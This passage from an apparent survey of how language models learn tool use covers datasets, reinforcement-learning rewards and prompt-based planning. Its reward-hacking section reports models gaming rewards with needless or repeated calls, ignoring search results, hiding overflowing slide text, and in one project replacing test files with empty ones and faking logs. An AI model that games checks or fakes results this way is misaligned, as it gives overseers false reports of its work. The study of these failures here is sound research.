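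If the TensorFlow Hub figures are right, three demonstrations closed most of the gap between GPT-4 and Gorilla. Three demonstrations can't teach a model hundreds of APIs, so GPT-4 probably knew many of them already and needed to see the answer format. Gorilla had learned that format from thousands of examples.

### ToolLLM: synthetic requests and real calls

APIBench contains only single calls, and nobody ran them to create the training data. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of longer tasks from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer web services such as weather reports and sports results. They collected 53,190 APIs and kept the 16,464 that worked reliably.

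ChatGPT read the documentation of a few APIs along with three requests written by experts, then wrote new requests and listed the APIs that each would need. For requests that needed several services, the researchers chose services from the same category or collection, because random combinations rarely fit into one natural request. ChatGPT then attempted each request by calling the real APIs and reading their results.

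In a ReAct loop, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Qin and colleagues therefore let ChatGPT abandon a failing series of calls, return to an earlier point and try something different, a procedure called depth-first search. ChatGPT completed 35.3% of requests with ReAct and 63.8% with depth-first search. The search takes more computation, but repeating ReAct until it had used as much raised its completion rate only to 44.5%. The researchers kept only the successful attempts, which left 126,486 examples, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on them to produce ToolLLaMA.

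An automatic judge, also based on ChatGPT, decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and it agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time. ChatGPT wrote the requests, solved them and helped to grade the solutions, so any blind spots it had could affect both the training data and the test scores.

### Checking synthetic calls

Later developers put more effort into verifying each example. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, retested the APIs from ToolLLM's collection, kept 3,539 that still worked and added 134 Python functions. They gave a language model the descriptions of a few APIs and some sample pairs, and it wrote new requests together with the calls that should answer them. Each example then had to pass three checks:

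1. Software reads the call and rejects it if the format is wrong or if it contains a function or argument that the descriptions don't include.
2. Software runs the call and rejects it if it fails, for example because of a missing argument or a timeout.
3. Another language model reads the request, the call and the result, and rejects the example if they don't fit together, as when a user asks for two things and the calls deliver one.

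Stronger models wrote better examples. Of 40,000 examples by DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion weights, 84% passed all three checks, compared with 34% for the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder. Running a call is not enough to catch bad examples. About 20,200 of DeepSeek-Coder's examples ran without error, but the third check rejected almost a third of them. A language model makes the judgment in that check, so some bad examples probably still pass.

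Liu and colleagues released about 60,000 examples that passed, under the name of xLAM, Salesforce's family of models for tool use. In 2024, a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on APIGen's data, ranked sixth on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calls, ahead of GPT-4o. *HyFunc* (2026) reports that ToolACE, another widely used dataset, comes from a pipeline in which several agents generate dialogues and two layers of checks verify them. *GenesisFunc* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that also combines dialogue between agents with several stages of verification.

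Correct examples can still make a poor training set if they are too much alike. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares a new dataset, designed for variety in the wording of requests and the values of arguments, with APIGen and ToolACE. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on each dataset and tested all the models on four kinds of request from the Berkeley leaderboard:

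| Correct calls (%) | No fine-tuning | APIGen | ToolACE | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function available, one call | 50.0 | 61.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| Several functions available, one call | 53.0 | 82.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| One function available, several calls | 48.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Several functions available, several calls | 34.5 | 83.5 | 55.0 | 80.0 |

All three datasets helped with every kind of request, but by very different amounts. The APIGen model was the best of all the models at the most complicated requests and the weakest of the fine-tuned models at the simplest. The results of fine-tuning therefore depend partly on the data, even when the model stays the same. The new dataset's advantage was smaller on the other datasets' test questions, where its model beat the ToolACE model by 4.2 points on APIGen's questions and the APIGen model by 3.8 points on ToolACE's.

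The other functions in a training example also matter, because a model learns little about choosing if the alternatives to a weather tool are an email tool and a bank tool. For *TOOLVERIFIER*, Mekala, Weston and colleagues (2024) created 173 imaginary tools, many of them in closely related groups, such as one that finds car dealers by price and another that finds them by car model. The tools did not need to exist because the model learned only to choose one, not to run it. Removing the examples in which all the alternatives were closely related to the correct tool lowered accuracy on weather requests by 6 points. Always listing the correct tool first lowered it by 5 points, because the model could then pick the answer by its position. *ToolLoop* (2026) automates the search for good alternatives by grouping functions whose descriptions have similar meanings and picking candidates that belong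 to the same usage scenario.

### Tools absent from the training data

Qin and colleagues designed their test to show whether supervised training helps with new tools, which Gorilla's test could not do. They gave the models documentation for the relevant APIs and varied how much the services differed from those in ToolLLaMA's training data. The table shows the percentage of single-service requests that each model completed using depth-first search.

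| | New requests, familiar services | New services, familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 57.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on services from new categories than on familiar ones. Two other LLaMA models, fine-tuned for conversation but not for tool use, completed none of the requests.

Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench. With the correct page in the prompt, 88.8% of its HuggingFace calls were correct, compared with 89.3% for the version of Gorilla trained with documentation. The gap was larger on Torch Hub (85.9% against 93.0%) and TensorFlow Hub (88.6% against 94.2%). ToolLLaMA had never trained on any of these APIs, or on code that loads machine-learning models, so it had learned something general about turning documentation into calls. Gorilla's 93.0% on Torch Hub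 is well above the 67.2% in its own paper, which is another sign that scores on that hub are unreliable.

ToolLLaMA did much worse in a different test. Mekala and colleagues gave several models a list of 17 unfamiliar tools for weather, home search, travel booking and cat pictures. ToolLLaMA chose the right tool for 38.9% of requests and got the whole call right for only 6.9%. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had no training on tool calls, got 76.4% right when the researchers prompted it to choose a tool first and then fill in the arguments using three demonstrations. This test is stricter than Qin and colleagues' because a call counts only if it returns exactly the same response as the reference call. The models also differed in size and prompts, so the result does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, but it does show that good results on new tools from one marketplace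 may not carry over to tools presented differently.

Mekala and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, within the same experiment. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on 555 examples of choosing among their imaginary tools. It chose correctly among the 17 real ones for 94.3% of requests, while the chat version, given only a prompt, was right for 88.1%. For complete calls, the figures were 81.4% and 76.4%. Adding a step in which the chat model generates and answers a question about the difference between the two best candidates raised the share of correct calls to 89.5%.

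Recent work also finds that supervised training transfers to new tools, but not completely. *ToolVQA* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images gained 21.2 and 18.4 points on two test sets with unseen tools. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning, several Qwen2.5 models selected tools with up to 25.8% higher precision on outside benchmarks. In *TInR* (2026), however, every baseline method did worse on unseen tools than on seen ones. The paper favors storing knowledge of tools in the model's weights, and reports that methods relying on external documentation did substantially worse, partly because retrievers supplied the wrong tools.

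Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, looked for the cause of such losses by changing one thing at a time. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 6,050 examples that used 12 tools for looking up places, distances and ticket prices. The place names in the database were invented, so the model couldn't answer from memory. In the test, they altered the tool `get_adult_cost_by_name` and updated its entry in the prompt to match, so the change wouldn't have affected a model that read the entry carefully.

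| Change to the ticket-price tool | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3 |
| A new name with the same meaning | 78.5 |
| The old name with a "1" inserted | 66.9 |
| A random identifier as the name | 66.8 |
| The old name on a tool with a different purpose, and a new name on the ticket-price tool | 40.8 |

Inserting a "1" into the name lowered accuracy by 15 points. When the old name belonged to a tool for a different purpose, the model often called that tool anyway, despite an instruction in the description not to. During fine-tuning, it had learned to link the task partly to the name. Even so, it gave about twice as many correct answers in this last test as the original Qwen2.5, which got 20.6% right. Lv and colleagues write that such problems grow as training continues, but in their tables the supervised model lost the largest share of its accuracy at the earliest point they measured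 and recovered some of it later.

More varied training data greatly reduced the problem. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the training examples, rewording tool names and descriptions in some and adding unexpected results or errors to others. The model had lost half its usual accuracy in the test with the misleading name, but it lost only 4% after training on the altered data. With the rewording alone, it lost 15%. *HyFunc* notes that the developers of Hammer, a family of small models for phones and other devices, took a related approach, masking functions in the training data to prevent overfitting.

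## Reinforcement learning: rewarding the outcome of tool use

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce recorded calls token by token, so the model learns only what the recordings contain. Most datasets keep only calls that worked, which gives the model little practice at reading an error message and trying again. Each recording also shows just one way to do a task, and another way might work better for the model.

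In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and a program scores each one, for example by comparing the answer with a known one. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. TALM's self-training was an early version of this, but it discarded failed attempts. A complete attempt, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results, is called a rollout.

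*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to use chemistry tools. The model called a tool that looks up a compound's structure, but wrote the argument name `compound_CID` with a space in place of the underscore. The tool server returned an error that named the unexpected argument, and the model repeated the call correctly. Every recorded call in the dataset succeeds, so the model can't have learned to correct a failed call by imitating those. It may have had some of the ability before this training. Developers can also put errors into supervised data, as Lv and colleagues did, but they have to guess which errors a model will meet, whereas in reinforcement learning the model meets the errors that its own calls cause.

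### One training step

Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each step has four parts:

1. The model attempts the same question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each rollout a reward.
3. Software compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens that the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one.

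Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, write the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the question is when the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The correct answer is 1918, and these are four invented rollouts:

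| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the architect, then for his year of birth, and answers 1918 | 1 | +1 |
| Searches once and answers 1973, the year the building opened | 0 | −1 |
| Answers 1920 without searching | 0 | −1 |
| Answers 1918 without searching | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each advantage is 1 or −1. If only the first rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and the others' about −0.6, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. *ToolVision* (2026) describes this as a blind spot, because a model that fails every time might have succeeded with a tool it didn't try.

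Every token the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. In the example, training equally reinforces the two searches in the first rollout and the direct answer in the last one. It would also reinforce a pointless third search if the answer was still correct.

The algorithm limits the size of each update. It maximizes the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where ρ is the new probability of a token divided by its old probability, ρ′ is ρ restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is a small number. Once the probability of a token in a good rollout has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, raising it further in that step does not increase the quantity being maximized.

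A rollout with searches contains long passages that the model didn't write. Without a correction, training would also make the words of those passages more or less likely. Developers therefore mask the tool output. Software marks each token with a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if a tool returned it, and only tokens marked 1 count in the update. The model still reads the masked passages. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained a 7-billion-weight model with and without masking. Averaged over seven question sets, it answered 43.1% of questions correctly with masking and 34.3% without.

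Jin and colleagues mostly used an older algorithm, PPO, which doesn't need a group because a second neural network estimates the expected reward. GRPO learned faster in their experiments, but its reward collapsed in long runs. Neither had consistently better final scores. The same methods can train a controller to assign work to other models.

### Three systems with different rewards

Search-R1, ReTool and ToolRL all appeared in March and April 2025. They differ in what the model does before reinforcement learning and in what earns a reward.

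| | Search-R1 | ReTool | ToolRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Search of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia | Code interpreter | Many tools, described in the prompt |
| Supervised training first | No | Yes | No, in the best version |
| Reward | 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | +1 for a correct answer, −1 otherwise | −3 to 4, with partial credit for each call |

Search-R1 gives no reward for searching. The prompt includes instructions on how to write a search and to search if the model lacks some knowledge, but the model searched more often as training went on because searching led to more correct answers. The 7-billion-weight model reached 43.1%, against 30.4% for an untrained model given search results for the question before answering, and 27.6% for one trained by reward without a search engine. With a 3-billion-weight model, the gain over the untrained model with search results was much smaller,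 32.5% against 27.0%.

Reinforcement learning with a search engine takes a very large number of searches, which commercial search engines charge for. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the search engine during training with a language model that wrote the documents, and made more of them useless as training progressed. A 3-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 34.5% when it later used Google, compared with 32.8% for one trained on Google itself.

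**ReTool** (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with imitation. The researchers took written solutions to math problems, used software to replace hand calculations with code and its results, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the rewritten solutions. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the final answer. They chose not to reward code merely for running, so that the model couldn't earn rewards for useless programs.

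The model solved 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems before any training, 40.9% after the supervised stage and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version that trained for longer but never used code reached only 40.0%, so neither the reward nor the supervised examples alone explains the result. After reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of responses contained code, and responses were 40% shorter than before it because short programs replaced long written calculations. START reached a similar score by imitation alone, but it began with a model that already wrote long chains of reasoning.

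**ToolRL** covers tools in general, where a task often has no single final answer to check. Its reward compares the model's calls with recorded correct ones, so training still requires recordings, but the tools don't have to run. A response in the right format earns 1 point. The calls score between −3 and 3 points, depending on how well the tool names, argument names and argument values match.

Suppose the correct call is `get_weather` with a location of Paris and units of Celsius, and the model gives the location but omits the units. The tool name earns 1. The argument names earn 0.5, because one of the two is present, and the values earn 1 out of a possible 2. The total is 2.5 out of 4, which is rescaled to 6 × 2.5/4 − 3 = 0.75. Adding the point for format gives a reward of 1.75, compared with 4 for a perfect call. If only perfect calls were rewarded, this near miss would score the same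 as a call to the wrong tool. Other developers have since made different choices. According to *MATCH* (2026), Tool-N1 has an all-or-nothing reward, while Tool-Zero changes how strictly it gives partial credit as training proceeds.

### Reward compared with imitation

Qian and colleagues trained several models in both ways on the same 4,000 examples, which came from ToolACE, xLAM and Hammer's data with masked names. The table shows the models' overall scores on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in percent.

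| | No training | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

Training with reward was clearly better than supervised training for the Qwen models and made no difference for Llama. The supervised baseline may have been weak, since the largest Qwen model performed worse after supervised training than before it. Qian and colleagues found that a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning made the final GRPO model worse in most cases, and they suspect that the supervised stage caused overfitting.

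Dariani and colleagues got the opposite result. Their chemistry questions need two to six tool calls, and later calls use the results of earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of final answers that a judge model accepted.

| | No training | Supervised | Reward | Supervised, then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 54.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
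| Qwen3, 4 billion | 53.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

Supervised training alone beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models. Dariani and colleagues explain that a supervised model learns from every token of a recorded solution, whereas a reward reduces a whole rollout to one number. Their reward also scored only the tool calls, while the supervised examples ended with a complete written answer. For Llama, adding reinforcement learning after supervised training improved the calls but lowered the share of acceptable answers from 69.5% to 64.0%.

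The two papers suggest that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends heavily on whether the reward measures what the developer wants. They don't show that one method is better in general, because they differ in tasks, supervised data and rewards.

### Demonstrations that disappear during training

Reinforcement learning can't start if the model never succeeds, because every reward in the group is then the same. ReTool deals with this through supervised training. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, deal with it through the prompt. Their method, ICRL, is a hybrid of in-context learning and fine-tuning:

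1. Each training prompt begins with three demonstrations of a question, some reasoning, a search, its results and an answer. GPT-5.2 wrote them.
2. The model attempts each question eight times, with up to six rounds of searching per attempt, and learns from the rewards by GRPO with masked tool output.
3. After a number of steps, training continues on new questions with two demonstrations.
4. In the last stage, there are no demonstrations, only the instructions. The number of valid searches rises during this stage.

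Training therefore stores the knowledge of how to search in the model's weights rather than in the prompt, so the trained model doesn't need demonstrations in its context window.

The results depended heavily on the schedule for removing demonstrations. When Ye and colleagues added a stage with one demonstration between the stages with two and none, the 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 75.4% to 20.8% on TriviaQA and from 53.6% to 26.8% on 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several facts. The model tended to stop searching too early. A more gradual schedule should, if anything, make the transition easier, so a drop this large suggests that the training is unstable. Ye and colleagues don't report a run without demonstrations, and Search-R1 learned to search from instructions alone, so it is unclear how much the demonstrations contributed.

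With the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, ICRL averaged 40.16% over five question sets, against 31.10% for Search-R1 and 17.64% for supervised fine-tuning. But the systems almost certainly didn't use the same search engine. The scores Ye and colleagues list for Search-R1 and supervised fine-tuning are identical, on all five sets, to those Jin and colleagues published a year earlier using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Ye and colleagues write in one place that all models received live Google results, and in another that their retriever was BM25, which ranks documents by keyword.

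The supervised baseline probably didn't search at all. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it scored 29.2% on TriviaQA and 10.4% on PopQA, close to the 28.8% and 10.8% that the untrained model scored answering from memory. The gap between 40.16% and 17.64% is therefore poor evidence that models learn tool use better from reward than from imitation.

However, live search doesn't obviously explain ICRL's lead over Search-R1. When Sun and colleagues trained and tested Search-R1 with Google, the matching 3-billion-weight model averaged 27.0% on the same five sets, lower than with the old Wikipedia. This is only a rough check, because they used a different algorithm and reward. A fair comparison would run both trained models with the same search engine on the same questions.

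ICRL's result in mathematics has a similar problem. Ye and colleagues report that their 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, using code, solved 64.1% of the 2024 AIME and 51.7% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 67.0% and 49.3% for ReTool. They list ReTool under the same Qwen3 model, but Feng and colleagues published those scores for the older, 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5.

### How a small penalty can teach needless calls

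ICRL's reward is 0.8 times the answer's accuracy plus 0.2 times a format score. The format score starts at 1 and loses points for violations such as a missing answer (0.5) or missing reasoning (0.15). It also loses 0.1 if the model never searches. With no other format violations, a correct answer therefore gets a reward of 1.00 if the model searched and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if it didn't.

This small difference in reward can have a large effect because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose the model already knows the answer to a question, and all eight rollouts are correct, four with a search and four without. The mean reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for right and wrong answers in the Sydney example. If half of the rollouts were wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.4, and the penalty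 would change the advantages by only about 0.05. The pressure to search is therefore strongest when the model can already answer the question without searching.

Ye and colleagues don't measure needless searches, and their scores wouldn't reveal them because most of the test questions benefit from searching. A similar reward did lead to needless tool calls in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), which studies models that can crop and zoom into images. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool much more often, including on problems the model could already solve without it, where a call could only do harm. The effect was much weaker for Qwen3-VL, which was already familiar with the tool.

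### Models that exploit the reward

When a reward doesn't match what its designers want, a model can learn to earn it without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. Dariani and colleagues saw this when they rewarded a model for how many of the correct tool calls it made, without penalizing extra ones. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the recorded solutions, and about half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of cases it reached its call limit without giving an answer. Once the reward also penalized extra calls, the average fell to 3.06 and every attempt ended with an answer.

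Penalties on tool calls can also make a model call tools too rarely. *S1-VL* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, initially gave rollouts with no tool calls the full score for tool use, and the model stopped calling tools altogether. The revised reward gave the full score for exactly one call, less for further calls, and a bonus for using a tool at all. This ended the collapse, but such a reward favors one call even when none is necessary.

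A model can also make sensible-looking tool calls but ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. One sign is that changing the content of the search results doesn't change the model's reasoning or answer. They consider search more vulnerable than code, because a program's error or wrong result usually shows in the answer. Their remedy requires the model to cite the passages it used and bases part of the reward on whether its judgment of a passage changes when software alters that passage.

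A model rewarded only for correct answers can still learn to call tools for bad reasons. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from Python. They put the meaningless tag `[WEB_INDEX_742]` in front of every factual question. When they later put the tag in front of school math problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Needless searches rarely made the answer wrong, so the reward didn't discourage them.

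Putting programming-related tags on the math problems in training had no such effect on the use of Python. During training, the model had improved greatly at the factual questions but hardly at all at math, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a model picks up these shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. The tag's meaning also matters, since programming tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

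Yang and colleagues removed the effect by having another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge each call and deducting 0.5 for each one it found unnecessary. Searches on the tagged school math problems fell to 0.2%. *ToolVision* instead compares a model's attempts with and without tools before reinforcement learning begins. The reward then favors calls only on questions where tools had helped. Both methods assess whether a call was necessary, which can't be determined from the final answer alone.

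### What laboratories disclose

Reports on large models released in 2026 describe training environments at length, and Lambert summarizes several of these reports. The one on Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, has about seven pages on the subject. The model's developers created more than 51 million sandboxes, isolated computers in which a model can run commands safely, and built imitations of Gmail, Notion and Slack. A single rollout could include thousands of tool calls. As the developers used more computing power for reinforcement learning, the model's scores and the number of steps it took per task both rose.

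The developers also vary the harness, the software that presents tools to the model and runs its calls. Kimi K3 was trained with the harnesses of several coding products, including Claude Code and Codex, because a model that practices with only one can overfit to it. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with at least two harnesses for each type of task. In Polar, a separate Nvidia experiment, reinforcement learning through the Codex harness raised a model's score on a software repair test from 3.8% to 26.4%. The same training through Qwen Code, a harness the model already handled well, raised its score only from 34.6% to 35.2%. Much of the improvement with Codex evidently came from learning to use an unfamiliar set of tools rather than learning to repair software.

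Nvidia reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 55.7% on a simulated customer-service test after supervised training, 82.7% after reinforcement learning, and 92.9% after a further stage in which it learned from specialist versions of itself. On software repair, reinforcement learning added only 2.3 points to 63.5%.

The reports also describe reward hacking. GLM-5 was rewarded for slides of the right proportions and learned to hide text that ran over the edge, so its developers fixed the software that displays the slides. Nvidia deletes later versions of the code from its repair tasks and blocks access to GitHub so the model can't look up the solution. In TMax, an open research project that Lambert worked on, models replaced test files with ones that did nothing and faked program logs.

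These sources give less detail about the algorithms and rewards. Kimi K3's report has one sentence on its reinforcement learning algorithm, which refers readers to the report on an earlier model. The figures Lambert quotes don't show whether a tool call itself raised or lowered the reward, or how often the finished models call tools needlessly. The developer guides from OpenAI and Anthropic mention training on tool formats but don't describe the rewards.

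## Chameleon: teaching tools through examples and descriptions in the prompt

Chameleon, from 2023, relies on the prompt alone to teach a language model about tools, so a developer can add a tool without training a model. Toolformer, Gorilla and the models trained by reward all learned about tools through training that changed their weights. Lu and colleagues gave Chameleon 13 tools, called modules. Seven are language models with different prompts, for jobs such as recalling background knowledge, writing search queries or working out a solution. The others include Bing web search, an image captioner, a text detector, a Python interpreter and a set of rules that extracts the final answer.

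### How a plan becomes an answer

In a ReAct loop, the model chooses one action at a time. Chameleon's planner, which is ChatGPT or GPT-4, writes the whole plan before any module runs. Lu and colleagues tested it on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, many with images, and on TabMWP, a set of math problems about tables. From a question and the four-part prompt described earlier, the planner P produces the plan

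p = P(x₀; I, M, G, D)

Here x₀ is the question with any table or image, and I is the instruction. M stands for the module descriptions, which include advice on when to use each module (the text detector, for example, suits charts, tables and maps). G stands for the constraints, such as putting the answer generator last, and D for the demonstrations, each of which pairs a question with a suitable list of modules. The plan p is a list of module names, m₁ to mₙ. Software matches each name to a program and runs the programs in order. At step t it computes

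yₜ = mₜ(xₜ₋₁; cₜ₋₁)

xₜ = update_input(xₜ₋₁, yₜ)

cₜ = update_cache(cₜ₋₁, yₜ)

The module's output is yₜ, and c is the cache, which stores information from earlier modules. Some modules change the input. For example, one cuts a table down to the relevant rows, so later modules receive only the shorter table. Others, like the text detector, add information to the cache. The output of the last module, yₙ, is the answer.

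One ScienceQA question shows an advertisement and asks for its main persuasive appeal. With GPT-4 as the planner, Chameleon ran four modules:

| Module | What it does | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|
| `Text_Detector` | reads the words in the ad | cache |
| `Knowledge_Retrieval` | writes background on the three persuasive appeals and how they differ | cache |
| `Solution_Generator` | uses the question, the ad's words and the background to reason toward an option | cache |
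| `Answer_Generator` | extracts the chosen option | final answer |

The language models in this chain receive only the words that the text detector found in the picture. For an ad that persuaded mainly through its imagery, the chain would also need the image captioner. The example is weak evidence of flexible planning, because the planner's prompt contains a demonstration, about the temperature of two gas samples, that uses the same four modules in the same order.

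### How much the tools added

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Writing programs" means that the model writes Python code, which software runs to get the answer.

| | ScienceQA | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result from prompting | 75.17 (GPT-3) | 81.8 (Codex) |
| ChatGPT, chain-of-thought | 78.31 | 82.03 |
| ChatGPT, writing programs | – | 89.49 |
| Chameleon with ChatGPT | 79.93 | 93.28 |
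| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 83.99 | 90.81 |
| GPT-4, writing programs | – | 96.93 |
| Chameleon with GPT-4 | 86.54 | 98.78 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 91.68 | 58.52 |

Lu and colleagues highlight that Chameleon with GPT-4 beat the earlier TabMWP record by 17 points. But Codex, an older OpenAI model, set that record on only part of the test. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than Codex just by writing programs, without Chameleon's other modules. Chameleon added the last 1.85 points, which is still a real improvement because it cut the share of wrong answers from 3.07% to 1.22%.

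Most of the advertised 11.37-point gain on ScienceQA also comes from replacing GPT-3 with GPT-4, which accounts for 8.82 points, while the modules account for 2.55. The modules helped most on questions with images, where accuracy rose from 71.49% to 77.64%. On questions with no image or accompanying text, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.89% to 92.13%.

A model with 738 million weights, fine-tuned on ScienceQA's training questions, beat Chameleon by about five points. On TabMWP, fine-tuned models did far worse than Chameleon, but they were small and lacked its tools. These results don't show whether prompting or training works better.

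### Weaknesses of planning in advance

When the planner produces an invalid plan, Chameleon's software substitutes a default one. On ScienceQA, a valid plan must end with the solution generator and the answer generator, and the default runs only those two modules, which amounts to ordinary chain-of-thought. On TabMWP, the default is to write, check and run a program. The accuracy figures can therefore include questions answered without the planner's help.

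Adding a module also takes more than writing a description of it. Lu and colleagues wrote the rules for updating the input and the cache by hand for each module. The modules based on language models need their own prompts, usually with more demonstrations.

The planner can't revise a plan when a module returns an unhelpful result. One TabMWP question asks how much money Oliver had after buying a basketball, and the table lists his balance after each purchase. The row-lookup module deleted every row except the one for the basketball. Without the other rows, the solution generator mistook the balance of $151.60 for the amount before the purchase and subtracted the price of $11.35 a second time.

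In another case, the question was whether a list of number pairs was a function, meaning that no first number has two different partners. The program stored the pairs in a Python dictionary, which keeps only one entry for each first number, so one of the two pairs beginning with 11 was lost. The module that checks programs found no fault, and the program answered "yes".

ChatGPT and GPT-4 also planned differently when given the same prompt. On ScienceQA, ChatGPT called web search for 3% of questions and GPT-4 for 11%. On TabMWP, ChatGPT used row lookup for 47% of questions and column lookup for 4%. Lu and colleagues write that the demonstrations strongly influenced ChatGPT's choices, while GPT-4 relied more on the descriptions. For example, GPT-4 always called the query generator along with web search, as the descriptions imply, and ChatGPT did not. This explanation is plausible, but testing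 it would require changing the demonstrations.

### Demonstrations compared with descriptions

Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, varied the number of demonstrations in the prompt, with and without tool descriptions. They used Chameleon's setup for ScienceQA and TabMWP. For NLVRv2, which asks whether a statement about two images is true, they used VisProg, a system in which a language model writes short programs that call vision tools. ChatGPT was the planner throughout.

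| Correct answers (%) | ScienceQA | TabMWP | NLVRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No descriptions or demonstrations | 78.25 | 84.13 | 0.00 |
| Descriptions only | 79.91 | 92.69 | 63.40 |
| Original system, with demonstrations | 79.20 | 93.88 | 69.1 |

In the last row, Chameleon had both descriptions and demonstrations, while VisProg had 12 demonstrations and no descriptions. Scores with descriptions alone were close to the original system's on the first two tests but almost six points lower on NLVRv2. Chameleon probably scored high without descriptions or demonstrations because its default sequences can answer many questions without a valid plan. VisProg scored zero in the same situation.

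The choice of demonstrations made a large difference when there were few of them. With two randomly chosen demonstrations and no descriptions, VisProg averaged 43.1% on NLVRv2, with a standard deviation of 16.1 points. With four, the standard deviation fell to 1.4 points.

These systems had at most 20 tools. To test a larger number, Hsieh and colleagues took 200 commands from Google Cloud's command-line software and renamed them so the models couldn't rely on memory. The command `gcloud compute create`, which sets up a virtual machine, became `llmvm compute make`. They then wrote 50 questions that each required at least two commands. The documentation for all 200 commands was too long for the prompt, so a retriever found the ten most relevant pages for each question, and software cut the text to 600 words.

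The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only when a model writes most of the right commands and few wrong ones. When the prompt included demonstrations, the score is an average over several sets of them, with the best set's score in brackets.

| GPT-3.5 | No documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 5 demonstrations | 0.18 (0.21) | 0.44 (0.47) |
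| 10 demonstrations | 0.19 (0.23) | 0.44 (0.48) |
| 15 demonstrations | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.42 (0.49) |

Documentation helped far more than demonstrations because a few examples can't cover 200 commands. In one case, the examples showed how to copy data but not how to set a port. The model guessed `-P`, which is correct for a similar Linux command, instead of the documented `--port`. Even with documentation, GPT-3.5 scored below 0.5.

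Hsieh and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are often unnecessary, and the averages support this. But the best sets of demonstrations improved on documentation alone, from 0.45 to as much as 0.49, so the difficulty is in finding good ones. The comparison also favors documentation in that the retriever chose pages to suit each question, while Hsieh and colleagues don't describe any such matching for the demonstrations.

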